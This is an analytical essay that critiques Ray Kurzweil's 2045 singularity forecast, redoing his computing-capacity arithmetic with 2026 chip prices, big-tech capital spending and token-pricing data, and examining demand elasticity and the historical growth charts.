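# Critiques of technological singularity forecasts: why growth in computing power and spending may not predict societal disruption

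## Kurzweil's calculation of the date 2045

The technological singularity is a predicted period in which machine intelligence makes technological change so fast that it transforms human life. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about the acceleration of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" in history, after which human affairs could not go on as before. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism, which he called an intelligence explosion. A machine that outdid every human at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a better machine, which could then build one better still. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularized the term "singularity" for what follows the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. He wrote in 1993 that he would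 be surprised if such intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

The best-known date, 2045, comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on text and speech recognition and later joined Google. Kurzweil (2006), in *Reinventing humanity*, defined the singularity as a future period of technological change so fast and far-reaching that it irreversibly alters human existence. He expects people to merge with machines rather than lose out to them. He uses "singularity" as a metaphor, because growth rates in his account become very large but stay finite. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2007 that definitions of the singularity conflict, since Kurzweil extends existing trends through the arrival of superhuman machines, while Good expected a sudden upswing at that point and Vinge thought prediction would fail there.

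### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil bases the date on a general claim about technology, which he sets out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He argues that progress compounds through positive feedback, because each generation of tools helps people make the next. Something that compounds at a steady rate grows exponentially, meaning that it multiplies by the same factor in every period, for instance doubling each year. Kurzweil also argues that the doubling time itself shrinks, because success attracts money, which speeds up the work.

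Kurzweil's main evidence is a chart of 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century, showing how much computing speed $1,000 bought in constant dollars. By his reading, that speed doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by about 2001. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Kurzweil grants that each technology follows an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up and levels off. He even expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he claims that a new technology takes over each time an old one levels off, so that the S-curves join into one continuing exponential. Four such transitions had taken place when he wrote, which is a real pattern but a short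 record on which to base a law.

The 2001 essay also contains a small mathematical model, and it is worth a look because it shows where money enters. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys, W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers, and N the yearly spending on computation. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that knowledge grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use:

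V = C₁W and dW/dt = C₂NV

With N constant, both V and W grow exponentially. If N also grows exponentially, the growth rate of W rises, and W becomes an exponential of an exponential. The solution printed in the essay grows more slowly, because its exponent rises only with the square of time, but Kurzweil fits a doubly exponential curve to his 49 machines. In his account, spending therefore both pays for computers and speeds up their improvement. The model has no term for discoveries becoming harder to make as the easy ones run out. A reader who thinks research works that way will reject the second equation and the shrinking doubling time that follows from it.

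### Brains, dollars and the multiplication

To compare brains with machines, Kurzweil measures both in calculations per second, here called operations per second. This is a rate, so a machine's total work is the rate multiplied by its running time. A computer that performs 10¹⁷ (a 1 followed by 17 zeros) operations per second does about 3 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Price-performance is the rate that one dollar of hardware buys, although Kurzweil usually quotes it per $1,000.

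Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing capacity by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections per neuron and 200 calculations per second per connection, which gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Four years later, in *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) treated 10¹⁶ as enough to reproduce what a brain does and 10¹⁹ as enough to simulate every nonlinear detail inside the neurons. Multiplying 10¹⁶ by ten billion people, a generous rounding of the world's population, gives 10²⁶ operations per second for all of humanity.

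Kurzweil acknowledged that these numbers are rough, but argued that exponential growth limits how much the errors matter. A thousandfold error amounts to ten doublings, so if price-performance doubles yearly, the larger brain estimate delays the hardware by about ten years. This defence works for errors in the amount of computation, but it doesn't address the possibility that the amount of computation is the wrong thing to measure.

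Under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity", Kurzweil wrote that the world spent more than $100 billion a year on computation in 2005, and he expected this to reach $1 trillion by 2030, which he called conservative. He forecast that $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ operations per second in the early 2030s. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the industry would add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ operations per second of capacity every year, as much as all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone would buy 10²⁶ operations per second.

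| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Operations per second for $1,000 | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Yearly spending on computation | $10¹² | about $10¹² |
| Lots of $1,000 in that spending | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| New capacity produced each year, in operations per second | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| New capacity compared with all human brains (10²⁶) | equal | a billion times greater |

Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity because he expected computing power to reach a billion times human brainpower by then, which he considered a profound expansion. He did not choose the early 2030s because computing power would then only match human brainpower.

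Nearly all the growth in computing capacity in Kurzweil's calculation comes from cheaper computation. Spending grows tenfold in the 25 years to 2030, a little under 10 per cent a year, and then stays constant while capacity rises a billionfold. Forecasts based on AI companies' rising investment depend much more on spending, so a slower fall in the cost of computation weakens them less than it weakens Kurzweil's.

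A billionfold rise is about thirty doublings. If the early 2030s means 2032, there are thirteen years to fit them into, so the price-performance of computation would have to double roughly every five months. In the same book, Kurzweil described it as doubling every year. Under his law the doubling time shrinks, but not by this much. The formula he fitted to his 49 machines in 2001 gives a doubling time of about ten months in 2032 and eight months in 2045. By the same formula, $1,000 of computation would not match all human brains until about 2049, the date he gave in the 2001 essay.

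The most likely explanation is that Kurzweil used inconsistent starting points. He added in parentheses that $1,000 would "probably" buy around 10²⁰ operations per second in the early 2030s, given specialised chips and spare capacity borrowed from other computers over the internet. Going from 10²⁰ to 10²⁶ in thirteen years requires a doubling every eight months, and his projection that $1,000 will buy 10⁴² in 2080 continues at almost exactly that pace. He therefore seems to have based the 2045 figure on the higher starting number. But with that number, yearly production in the early 2030s would be 10²⁹ operations per second, a thousand times the capacity of all human brains, whereas he wrote that the two would be "roughly equal".

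### Where the software was to come from

Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that computing capacity is "necessary but not sufficient" for machine intelligence, and he called the software of intelligence even more critical. He expected this software to come mainly from reverse-engineering the brain by scanning it in increasing detail, building working models of its regions, and applying the principles to machines.

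Kurzweil thought that efforts to model the brain could keep pace with computing hardware. By his account, the resolution of brain scanners and the size of the databases they fed were doubling about once a year, and models followed soon after the data. He also argued that the brain's initial design must be fairly compact. The human genome holds about 800 million bytes, which he estimated would compress to between 30 and 100 million, with only about half of that describing the brain. He attributed the rest of an adult brain's complexity to repeated wiring and experience.

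The working models Kurzweil could cite were small. A group at the University of Texas had simulated the cerebellum, which handles coordination and timing, using more than 10,000 neurons and 300,000 synapses. The researchers trained the simulation to link a tone with a puff of air to the eye, as experimenters do with people and rabbits, and its learning reasonably matched the experimental results. When they deleted parts of the simulated network, it behaved like rabbits with injuries to the same region. These results are good evidence that the model captured something of how the cerebellum works. But the cerebellum holds more than half of the brain's neurons, so on Kurzweil's count of 100 billion, the simulation covered only about one in five million of the cerebellum's neurons. Kurzweil thought enlarging it would not be difficult.

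Brain scanning was Kurzweil's preferred route, and much of the criticism focuses on it, including a well-known 2011 essay by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. But in 2001 Kurzweil also described training large neural networks to understand language. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century and then to work through the world's books and journals. This is much closer to how today's language models were developed than brain scanning is. With both the hardware and software in place, he expected a computer to pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that judges who exchange typed messages with it could not tell it from a person.

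### What AI Impacts found missing

The most careful published reconstruction of the argument is *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies forecasts about AI. The group broke the calculation into eight steps and found gaps in several.

The largest objection concerns the threshold. It is unclear why disruption should begin at a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and not in the early 2030s, when machines equal to all human brains would already be added every year. AI Impacts allows that a billion might serve as an upper bound, by which something dramatic ought to have happened, but no derivation supports it as a prediction of when. Kurzweil has a partial answer, since the threshold hardly matters if capacity doubles every five months. Counting from 2032, it would reach a thousand times human capacity in about 2036 and a trillion times in about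 2049. But that answer depends wholly on the five-month doubling time. If doubling is slower, the same range of thresholds spreads over many decades, and the choice of a billion determines the date.

AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares one year's production of hardware with the total stock of human brains, when he should use the total stock of machines. The group rightly considers this a minor error. If spending stays level and computing power per dollar doubles every year, all the older machines together have no more computing power than the current year's output, so the correction at most doubles the total and moves the date by about a year.

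Another gap in the argument is the step from equal computing capacity to superior intelligence. Kurzweil argues that machines will surpass human intelligence once they match the brain's operations per second, because they share knowledge easily, remember accurately and can always run at full capacity. AI Impacts replies that a machine can have some advantages without being better overall. Pocket calculators, for example, have had perfect accuracy for decades without surpassing human intelligence.

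For the software, Kurzweil argued that understanding of the brain was growing exponentially, but he did not convert this growth into years or compare it with the growth of hardware. AI Impacts points out that fast growth, without such an estimate, does not show that the software will be ready on time. A quantity can double every year and still be far from its goal in 2045 if the goal is far enough away, and nobody in 2005 knew how much understanding was required. This seems the most serious of the four objections, because the forecast has no basis for a date without an estimate for software, whereas the errors in the hardware calculations would shift the date by a few years or a few decades.

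### The 2024 version

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept the law of accelerating returns, the 2029 date for the Turing test and the 2045 date for the singularity, and wrote that the world was on schedule. *The Prophet*, a review of the book in The New Republic, found him more confident than before. However, his figure for the size of the singularity has changed. He now describes it as people extending their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, through connections between the brain's outer layer and computers in the cloud. His 2005 calculation used a figure of a billion, and *Machines of Loving Grace (2025)* quotes him as saying that people will multiply their effective intelligence "a billion fold" by merging with machines. This may not be a retraction, because the 2005 figure measured yearly production of hardware, while the other two measure the reach of human minds. Still,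 the size of the event changed a thousandfold and its date stayed the same, which suggests that the date does not depend closely on the size.

Kurzweil's explanation of progress in software has also changed. He now credits better algorithms and large amounts of data for the progress of AI, and cites language models such as GPT-4 and Gemini. He says deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on examples, is recreating the powers of the human neocortex.

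He also reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, with a doubling time of about sixteen months. That growth is enormous by the standards of any other industry, but slower than the yearly doubling in the 2005 book. At that rate, thirty doublings take forty years instead of thirteen. For the original calculation to still give 2045, the improvement would have to become about three times as fast in the 2030s.

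### Four links from spending to disruption

Kurzweil's forecast, and the newer ones that extrapolate AI spending, ask the reader to accept four links:

1. **Spending to computation.** Money spent on hardware, buildings and power turns into operations per second. Kurzweil covers this link with price-performance and a spending estimate, and it is the only one for which he offers a full set of numbers.
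2. **Computation to capability.** More operations per second turn into AI systems that can do more, as measured on defined tasks. Kurzweil covers it with the comparison to the brain and the expectation that software will arrive in time.
3. **Capability to economic output.** Systems that perform well on tasks turn into more goods and services. No figure for output appears in the 2045 calculation.
4. **Output to societal disruption.** Economic change becomes large and fast enough to alter work, institutions or security across a society, and not just inside the computing industry. Here Kurzweil relies on a definition: he calls a billionfold expansion of intelligence a profound and disruptive transformation, and the date follows.

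If any link in the chain fails, the forecast no longer follows, even if the growth before that link continues. For example, chips can keep getting cheaper for decades while offices and hospitals change slowly. Critics sometimes forget that capability can also rise faster than hardware if software improves, so a slowdown in price-performance does not by itself refute the forecast. In Kurzweil's account, the links also form a loop, because better computers help engineers design better computers and higher income pays for more of them. If that loop is strong, it amplifies small gains early in the chain, and measuring each link separately will understate the total effect.

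## Chip and spending statistics, with the calculation redone

The first link in Kurzweil's forecast, from spending to computation, is the easiest to test because computer prices and company budgets are recorded. The Yale economist William Nordhaus compiled a price series going back to the nineteenth century. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), he reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53 per cent a year between 1940 and 2014, after adjusting for inflation.

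The 53 per cent figure can't be right as he words it. A cost that falls by 53 per cent a year for 74 years shrinks by about 24 powers of ten, but the vertical scale of Nordhaus's chart covers only 16. The figure fits the chart if operations per dollar grew by 53 per cent a year, which compounds to just under 14 powers of ten. On that reading, the cost fell by about 35 per cent a year, and price-performance doubled about every twenty months. His wording would imply a doubling every eleven months, close to the yearly doubling in Kurzweil's 2005 book.

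Recent estimates agree with the slower reading. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that computation per dollar has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year over six decades, doubling every 20 to 21 months. Kurzweil's 2024 figure was a doubling every 16 months. Both figures describe fast, sustained growth, which is strong evidence against the claim that exponential growth in computing is a myth. But the law of accelerating returns also requires the growth rate to rise, and the rate for recent decades is about the same as Nordhaus's average since 1940. Nordhaus saw a possible slowing of chip speeds in the decade before he wrote, though he thought that parallel machines, cloud computing and better software had made up for it in many applications.

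### Spending has run ahead of Kurzweil's forecast

Kurzweil's forecast for spending was more accurate. He expected the world to spend $1 trillion a year on computation by 2030, and four American companies may together spend more than that in 2027. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) collects the companies' guidance on capital spending, which is money spent on long-lived assets such as servers, buildings and power equipment.

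| | Forecast for 2026, made in January | Forecast for 2026, made in October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. None has given a figure for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald guesses that the four will spend a trillion dollars. Bank of America estimates that the largest data-centre operators will spend up to $1,163 billion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). SpaceX plans to spend another $278 billion on data centres in 2027, according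 to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times.

Kurzweil's trillion covers everything the world spends on computation, including the laptops and phones that households buy, while the totals above cover only four buyers. Those totals also include a lot of spending on things other than computing equipment. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter went on servers and networking equipment, and 35 per cent went on data centres. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion, and the rest of Amazon includes a delivery business. Inflation also makes a 2026 dollar worth less than a dollar was in 2005, when Kurzweil made his forecast. Even so, he was right to call his spending forecast conservative.

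### The multiplication with 2026 figures

The middle of the companies' range is $730 billion. If all four put 65 per cent of that into servers and networking, as Alphabet does with its infrastructure money, they would spend about $475 billion a year on them. This assumption favours the forecast, because Amazon also spends money on warehouses.

The other input is a data-centre AI chip, assumed to cost $40,000, including its share of the server, and to perform 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers. These round figures are of the right order for chips of the mid-2020s but don't come from a manufacturer. A twofold error in the price or the speed would move the results by 0.3 of a power of ten, which matters little.

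The width of the numbers, measured in binary digits (16 for a 16-bit number), matters about as much. Each time the width is halved, a chip can usually do about twice as many operations per second, but the arithmetic is less precise. Many AI models still work well with the lower precision. Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power in "calculations" without specifying how precise they were, so his argument doesn't determine which row of the table below to use.

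| Width of numbers | Operations per second for $1,000 | Shortfall from 10¹⁷ | New capacity from $475 billion | Shortfall from 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 5 × 10¹³ | 3.3 powers of ten | 2.4 × 10²² | 3.6 powers of ten |
| 8-bit | 1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.0 powers of ten | 4.8 × 10²² | 3.3 powers of ten |
| 4-bit | 2 × 10¹⁴ | 2.7 powers of ten | 9.5 × 10²² | 3.0 powers of ten |

Price-performance in 2026 is therefore 500 to 2,000 times lower than Kurzweil forecast for the early 2030s, and yearly capacity is 1,000 to 4,000 times lower. If computation per dollar keeps growing by 1.5 times a year, it will rise about elevenfold by 2032, still short by 1.6 orders of magnitude with 4-bit numbers and 2.2 with 16-bit. At that pace, $1,000 would buy 10¹⁷ operations per second some time between 2041 and 2045. Kurzweil's forecast requires it to buy a billion times as much by then, which would take another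 51 years at the same pace.

Kurzweil forecast enough computing capacity to outnumber humanity, and the shortfall is large relative to that forecast but small relative to the growth in computing over the last eighty years. On his estimate of 10¹⁶ operations per second for one brain, hardware equivalent to a brain costs between $50,000 and $200,000, and the four companies are adding the equivalent of 2 to 10 million brains a year. If that estimate is anywhere near correct, hardware stopped being the obstacle to a single humanlike machine some time ago.

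The same figures give a rough estimate of installed capacity. Spending by the largest firms nearly doubled in 2026, and each dollar bought about 1.5 times as much computing capacity as the year before, so the capacity added each year is growing by a factor of about 2.9. At that rate, the capacity added in all earlier years totals only about half of what is added in the current year. These companies' AI hardware would then total about 3.6 × 10²² operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, without subtracting retired machines. The mismatch that AI Impacts noted between one year's machines and the total stock is therefore smaller still.

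### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

Most of the growth in the current boom comes from higher spending, whereas almost all the growth in Kurzweil's table came from cheaper chips. Genewein and colleagues report that investment in AI hardware has grown roughly 2.5 times a year over the last decade, while computation per dollar has grown 1.5 times a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.75, close to the roughly fourfold annual growth in the largest training runs, the computations that produce a model before anyone uses it. Measured in doublings, spending accounts for about 70 per cent of the growth and better hardware for about 30 per cent.

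Over ten years, hardware that improves by a factor of 1.5 each year becomes about 58 times better, while investment that grows by a factor of 2.5 each year becomes about 9,500 times larger.

Spending seems to have played a smaller part in earlier growth. Nordhaus found that the speed of the fastest supercomputers rose by 82 per cent a year between 2007 and 2016. If operations per dollar grew at their long-run rate of 53 per cent a year over that period, bigger machines supplied a bit under a third of the increase. This comparison is only indicative, because it sets a ten-year period against a 74-year average, but it suggests that the large role of spending is new to the 2020s. Computation now quadruples each year mostly because of higher spending rather than Moore's law.

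Better hardware stays available after a boom ends, but buyers have to fund their budgets again every year. Spending can also rise without buying more computation, because when suppliers can't expand, buyers with more money bid up the price of the existing supply.

### How long the spending can grow

The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) summarises a paper by Stijn van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School that covers the same four companies plus Oracle. The five companies' capital spending rose from $97 billion in 2020 to $416 billion in 2025, with $801 billion forecast for 2026. Van Nieuwerburgh expects AI investment in the United States to average 3.6 per cent of national output from 2025 to 2032. Investment in railways was 2.2 per cent of output between 1870 and 1890, and investment in highways was 1.1 per cent between 1956 and 1973.

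Suppose world output stays at $120 trillion a year. The table extends the five companies' spending from $801 billion at three growth rates.

| Yearly growth | Where the rate comes from | Spending exceeds world output in |
|---|---|---|
| 93 per cent | the rise from 2025 to 2026 | 2034 |
| 45 per cent | Bank of America's upper estimate for 2027, against $801 billion | 2040 |
| 34 per cent | the average from 2020 to 2025 | 2044 |

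If world output grew by 5 per cent a year in money terms, the first date would move by less than a year and the last by three or four. The calculation shows how soon the present growth rate has to fall, since nobody forecasts that five companies will spend the world's entire income on data centres. If the limit were 5 per cent of world output, already an extraordinary share for one kind of equipment, spending would reach it in about 2029.

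If spending grows no faster than the economy, most of the growth in computation disappears. A tenfold rise in yearly production of computing power takes a little over two years at the 2026 pace, but would take nearly six if it came only from cheaper chips. This is a problem for any forecast that extends the past trend in training computation into the late 2030s. Genewein and colleagues extend the trends of the past decade for another ten years and get a ten-billionfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that also counts more efficient software. The spending part of that rise is the 9,500-fold increase, which, starting from $475 billion, would bring spending to nearly forty times world output. They anticipate this objection and redo the calculation without growth in investment, and find that better hardware and software would still cut the computing cost of today's AI work at least fourfold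 a year. Their argument that present AI abilities will become very cheap therefore doesn't depend on growth in spending, though the ten-billionfold figure does.

Forecasters could reply that if AI makes the economy much larger, the economy can afford much more AI, so a ceiling calculated from today's output is too low. This argument is coherent, and it is the loop that Kurzweil described. But it assumes that gains in AI capability already raise economic output enough to pay for the growth in computing power.

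Financing may limit spending sooner than output does. The five companies' capital spending rose from 38 per cent of their operating cash flow in 2020 to nearly 69 per cent in 2025, and is forecast to reach 113 per cent in 2026. To cover the shortfall, they have to borrow, sell securities or lease capacity from others who borrow. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta all spent more than their businesses brought in, by a combined total of about $45 billion. But Alphabet alone had committed to $924 billion of future purchases, so a good deal of further spending is already under contract.

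Growth in computing power also faces physical limits. At $40,000 per chip, $475 billion buys about 12 million chips in a year. If each draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and its share of the server, one year's purchases need 18 gigawatts, roughly the output of eighteen large nuclear reactors. Kurzweil's target for 2032 is 10²⁶ operations per second of new capacity. If the chips use 4-bit arithmetic and keep improving, and extra spending covers the remaining shortfall, the servers would cost about $44 trillion and draw some 1,600 gigawatts, nearly half of the world's average electricity generation today. Chips that do more work per watt without costing more would reduce the power needed, but they would have to improve a great deal in six years. Building sites is already causing delays, and Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering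 capacity.

Memory limits computation in two ways. An AI chip needs fast memory mounted beside it, so a shortage of memory chips limits the supply of complete machines, however many processors the factories make. Memory also slows the machines that do get built, because processors sit idle while they wait for data, and the rated speeds used above don't account for this waiting. The problem predates the AI boom. Robb Lutton, whose company sold image-processing software to printers, commented on a 2005 blog post about Kurzweil that the time to process his customers' files had halved about once a decade, while processors doubled in speed every two years, because memory, disks and internal connections lagged behind. One business's experience is weak evidence about computing in general, but processors do lose time waiting for data, so the capacities in the table are upper limits.

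### Quiggin's knife-edge

Lutton was answering a post whose economic argument about Kurzweil is still relevant. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, the Australian economist John Quiggin, blogging as John Q (2005), accepted that computing would keep getting cheaper at roughly the rate of Moore's law, but thought its economic effect would depend on how people used it. If they used computers for mostly the same things as before, only much faster, computing would become a nearly free good, its contribution to economic growth would fade, and the rest of the economy would carry on as usual. If digital methods instead kept displacing others in one activity after another, as they had in photography and music, each converted activity would start to improve at the computer industry's pace. Quiggin's example was communications, where he put technical progress at 4 or 5 per cent a year for decades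 and then at 70 per cent from around 1990. He thought a few years of growth like that across the whole economy would make most economic calculations irrelevant.

Which of these happens depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If the elasticity is a constant ε, the quantity bought is proportional to P^(−ε), where P is the price. Spending is price times quantity, so it is proportional to P^(1−ε). When the price halves, spending changes by a factor of 2^(ε−1):

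- With ε = 1.5, spending rises by about 41 per cent.
- With ε = 1, spending stays the same.
- With ε = 0.5, spending falls by about 29 per cent.

After ten halvings, which take about seventeen years at the current rate of hardware improvement, spending is 32 times larger in the first case and 32 times smaller in the last. Quiggin wrote of a knife-edge because only an elasticity very close to one keeps computing at a steady share of the economy. In 2005 he guessed that the elasticity was slightly above one.

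Quiggin allowed that there might be good reasons for an elasticity so close to one. Weather forecasting, he suggested, improves at a steady rate only if the computation behind it grows exponentially, and perhaps most problems end up that way. He repeated the suggestion a week or so later in *Singularity draft review* (2005), where he accepted readers' correction of the mathematical term he had used for such problems, but the idea still holds. Suppose the value of computation rises with the logarithm of its quantity Q, so that every doubling adds the same benefit. The benefit of one more unit is then a/Q, where a is a constant. Buyers keep buying until that benefit equals the price P, which gives P = a/Q, or PQ = a. Spending is therefore constant whatever the price, and the elasticity is exactly one. So if the returns to computation are logarithmic, an elasticity of one doesn't require a coincidence,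 and falling chip prices never cause spending on computation to take over the economy.

An elasticity above one can't last forever, because computing can't take more than the whole of spending, so explosive growth must eventually slow. Cheaper hardware alone also can't explain the present boom unless demand is extremely elastic. If prices fall by a factor of 1.5 a year, the elasticity would have to be about 2.6 to produce the 93 per cent rise in capital spending in 2026. It seems more likely that AI models got better and companies are building ahead of expected demand, neither of which is a response to price.

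### What buyers of AI did when prices fell

Quiggin republished the draft review on 29 November 2026 with a new introduction. In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, he wrote that most of the review applies to the current AI boom (Quiggin, 2026). He described two possible outcomes. If superintelligent agents arrive, AI could grow until it takes over the economy. If they don't, he expected a few fields such as coding and mathematics to change radically while others hardly change, society to gain a good deal, and most of the money put into data centres to be lost. He thought the second outcome looked "a bit more plausible" at the time, but said no one could tell for sure.

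His evidence was a chart published two days earlier, based on data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models. AI companies charge business customers by the token, a word or word fragment that a model reads or writes. In *Chart of the Day*, Kedrosky (2026) reported that token prices were falling thirteenfold a year while spending on tokens had gone flat, and concluded that the elasticity of demand was approaching zero.

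OpenRouter's numbers don't support an elasticity near zero. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) gives an elasticity measure of 5.5 for the second quarter of 2026, 1.6 for the third and 1.2 for the fourth up to 16 November. At an elasticity of zero, buyers would have used no more tokens as prices dropped, and their spending would have fallen as fast as the price. In the latest four weeks they used 39 per cent more tokens and spent the same amount, which is an elasticity of one. Kedrosky seems to have mistaken zero growth in spending for zero elasticity. The fall from 5.5 to 1.2 is still striking, and it brings the measure closer to Quiggin's knife-edge.

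Ramp, which issues corporate payment cards and can therefore see what American businesses pay for AI, has similar data. Its co-chief executive, Eric Glyman, said in November that cheaper AI had stopped raising total spending over the previous two months, according to Freedom Bunker's *It's Very Clear In The Data* (2026). He suggested that the models had become good enough for much of the work businesses buy them for, so a smarter one would add little to tasks such as accounting. He also said that a new generation of models might revive the growth. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) puts the rise in token spending at 42 per cent in July, 1.5 per cent across August and September together, and 1.65 per cent in October.

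Over longer periods the picture is much better for the AI companies.

| Data | Tokens used | Money spent | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRouter, early January to mid-November 2026 | 44 times | 7.6 times | 2.2 |
| Ramp's customers, as compared by Tunguz | 11.1 times | 4.7 times | 2.8 |
| OpenRouter, latest four weeks | 1.39 times | about the same | 1.0 |

The Ramp row comes from *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?* by Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist who finds evidence on both sides. *Jevons Paradox in AI* by Dubach (2026) is more sceptical because, although Google processes 330 times as many tokens as two years ago, prices have fallen almost as fast, which again puts the elasticity close to one.

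None of these numbers is strictly an elasticity, which compares purchases at two prices with everything else unchanged. In 2026 new customers arrived, models improved and people found new uses for them, all of which raised token sales regardless of price. The high full-year figures therefore overstate how strongly buyers respond to a price cut. Similarly, the low autumn figures might reflect a pause in adoption, or buyers moving simple jobs to cheaper models. OpenRouter itself gave a similar explanation, according to 聯合新聞網's *難怪Anthropic本周跌破發行價 支持AI成長展望的經濟理論已失靈* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. It said that demand for computation is still strong and that customers have become better at economising on it. EconoTimes notes that OpenRouter's figures leave out subscriptions and direct purchases from AI companies, and that a token doesn't represent a fixed amount of computation, because some models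 need more hardware than others to produce one. A few flat months on two platforms are a reason to watch the next few quarters, but they are far too little evidence to settle an argument about the economy of the 2030s.

### The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic

AI companies' revenue is the best evidence against the flat token charts. Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to the prospectus for its November share sale, and Tunguz reports that the same document shows sales growing 13.6-fold. OpenAI has told investors to expect revenue of $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, according to Freedom Bunker, citing the Financial Times. Sales can grow this much while prices fall only if customers are finding much more to do with the product.

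However, about 80 per cent of Anthropic's first-half revenue came from metered use, the kind of spending that stopped growing on Ramp in the autumn. Part of its growth also came from signing up new customers, and the supply of those is limited. The share of businesses on Ramp that pay Anthropic rose from 16.6 to 44.8 per cent in a year, while OpenAI's share stayed at 40.6 per cent. OpenAI's figure for 2027 is still only a plan.

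If Anthropic's revenue in the second half of 2026 only matched its first half, OpenAI and Anthropic would together take in about $68 billion that year, less than a tenth of capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. But the equipment lasts for years and also runs the four companies' own products, so this comparison makes the gap look too large. Alphabet expects its servers to last six years. Over that period, the $475 billion of 2026 servers would cost about $79 billion a year, before electricity, buildings and staff. OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue would cover less than half of that annual cost, and its planned 2027 revenue would exceed it by $26 billion.

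## Historical growth curves, exponential or levelling off

Kurzweil's forecast assumes that past growth in computing will continue, and he supported that assumption with two kinds of historical chart. The computing charts, such as the one of 49 machines, have a logarithmic vertical scale, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, so exponential growth appears as a straight line. The other charts plot milestones in the history of the universe and rest on much weaker evidence.

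### How the milestone charts were built

Most of the milestone data came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecasting consultant who became one of Kurzweil's most persistent critics. *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* (Modis, 2002) used thirteen lists containing 302 turning points between the Big Bang and the present. Modis merged clusters of these events into 28 "canonical" milestones, ending with the internet. Kurzweil plotted how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on two logarithmic axes. The points fell close to a straight line sloping down towards the present, which he took as a sign that biological evolution and technology form one accelerating process.

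In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2006) explained how poor some of these data were. One list consisted of his own guesses. Another reached him without dates, so he added them. A third was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for his class. Only Carl Sagan's Cosmic Calendar covered the whole period with dates. Kurzweil claimed fifteen independent sources, but one was the average of thirteen others.

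The straight line on Kurzweil's chart could also arise because people remember recent events better than old ones. Suppose that, for this reason, someone lists turning points from 1,000, 500, 250 and 125 years ago. The gap between each event and the next is half the earlier event's age, which gives a straight line on the chart even if history never accelerated. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, raised this possibility about his own data. Someone had told him that Facebook belonged on the list beside the internet, and he wondered whether people a thousand years from now would have heard of either.

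### Why the take-off always looks close

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, described another problem with the milestone chart on his blog, The Technium. The line runs down to the present no matter when someone draws it. Someone using Kurzweil's method in 1800, with the events known then, would have concluded that the singularity was about to happen.

In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, Kurzweil objected that the blogger Kevin Drum had extended the line on the milestone chart, which has two logarithmic axes. Kurzweil wrote that a line can be validly extended only when time is on a linear scale. He is right, but this means the milestone chart can't be used to predict when anything will happen, so the forecast has to depend on the computing charts.

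Kelly's point also applies to those charts. An exponential curve has no "knee", although Kurzweil used the word for the stage where the curve starts to look explosive, and placed the present near it. If a quantity grows as e^(kt), waiting s years multiplies every value by e^(ks), which looks the same as relabelling the vertical axis. The past therefore looks flat and the future steep from any point on the curve. Modis drew one exponential at four magnifications, and its apparent knee moved from time 70 to time 7.

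People have wrongly extrapolated exponential growth before. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* that the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal extraction kept doubling and derived a "Law of Acceleration" from it. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

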